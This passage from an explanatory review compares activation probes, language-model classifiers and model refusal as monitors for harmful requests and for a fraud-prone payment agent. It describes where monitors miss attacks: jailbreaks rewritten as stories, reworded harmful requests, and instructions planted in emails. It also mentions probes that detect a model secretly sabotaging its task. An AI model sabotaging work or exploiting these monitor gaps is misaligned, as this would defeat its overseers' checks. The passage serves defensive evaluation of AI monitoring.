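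| Missed, attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.6% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. The linear probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt because averaging hides a few harmful tokens. The weighted error looks low compared with the other rows because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Those weights suit a chat service with millions of harmless users, but a payment service might choose different ones because a missed fraud can cost 48,000 euros.

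The probe and the language model work better together. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases alone and refers prompts that score between two thresholds to the language model. One cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate cascade referred about 8% of prompts according to the paper's main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. For the payment agent, the manifest would need to include both thresholds and the language model's hash.

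The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini for its users, which is good evidence that probes are practical in a large service. But the study covers only inputs, so its error rates do not show how well a probe would judge a finished tool call.

### Whether a probe catches what the model would not refuse

A safety-trained model already refuses many harmful requests, and a refused request never becomes a tool call. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) therefore compares 38 activation-based monitors with refusal across 15 open models. The test used harmful requests reworded to look harmless and harmless requests reworded to look harmful. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that the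 monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

A linear probe applied at the last token of the user's request caught 31% of the harmful requests, about as many as refusal did. A classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text caught 33%. The monitors had all ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly when the requests were like those in the training data, so the rewording caused most of the loss.

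One monitor caught 44% at the last token before the reply. But its scores closely followed each model's decision to refuse, as did the scores of every monitor that beat refusal on the full test set. Part of the gain also came from the fact that the study counted refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful requests that counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

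The payment gate receives only calls that the model has agreed to write, so the most relevant result is that the monitor caught 18% of the harmful requests counted as answered. A probe can catch 44% of all harmful requests and still add little to a gate if the model would have refused most of those anyway.

The operator probably knows of very few real frauds. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from only one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than the same number as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding one positive written by a language model for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty for each made the probes worse.

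These results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only cases in which the model knew the right answer. When they tested the email spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives no longer gave a clear benefit. A more practical approach may be to add examples from the intended setting. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding only 32.

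### How far the studies conflict

The studies mostly answer different questions. Kramár and colleagues compare probes with a language-model classifier but do not report how many of the attacks Gemini would have refused, so the 91% of short attacks their probe caught may include many that would have failed anyway. Mishra and colleagues did not test models above 32 billion parameters or probes that combine scores from many tokens, the kind that did best in the Gemini study. Tyagi and Heimersheim measure how much training data a probe needs and do not compare probes with refusal. All three studies found weaker or less certain results on inputs unlike the training data.

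Findings conflict more over whether activations reveal anything that the text does not. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage by the model itself beat every text monitor limited to the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. It also warns that false alarms could be a problem in real use. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' findings, because a model that is secretly sabotaging a task may represent that fact internally, while a harmful request is already in the text.

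Invoice fraud is closer to the harmful request. The fraudster tries to make the model believe that the invoice is genuine, and *Telling FIBS* notes that its probes can only be as accurate as the model's belief. If the fraudster succeeds, a probe for bad intent has nothing to detect. The payment probe would instead have to recognise signs of the deception, such as an instruction inside an email, and a text classifier might do that equally well.

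The operator can settle this for its own service. It should collect payments that the model proposed, including some prompted by staged frauds, and keep one type of fraud out of the training data. It should then set the threshold on one group of genuine payments, measure false alarms on another, and train a text classifier on the same examples for comparison. The sample has to be large enough to estimate the catch rate precisely. If the probe catches 90 of 100 staged frauds, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.
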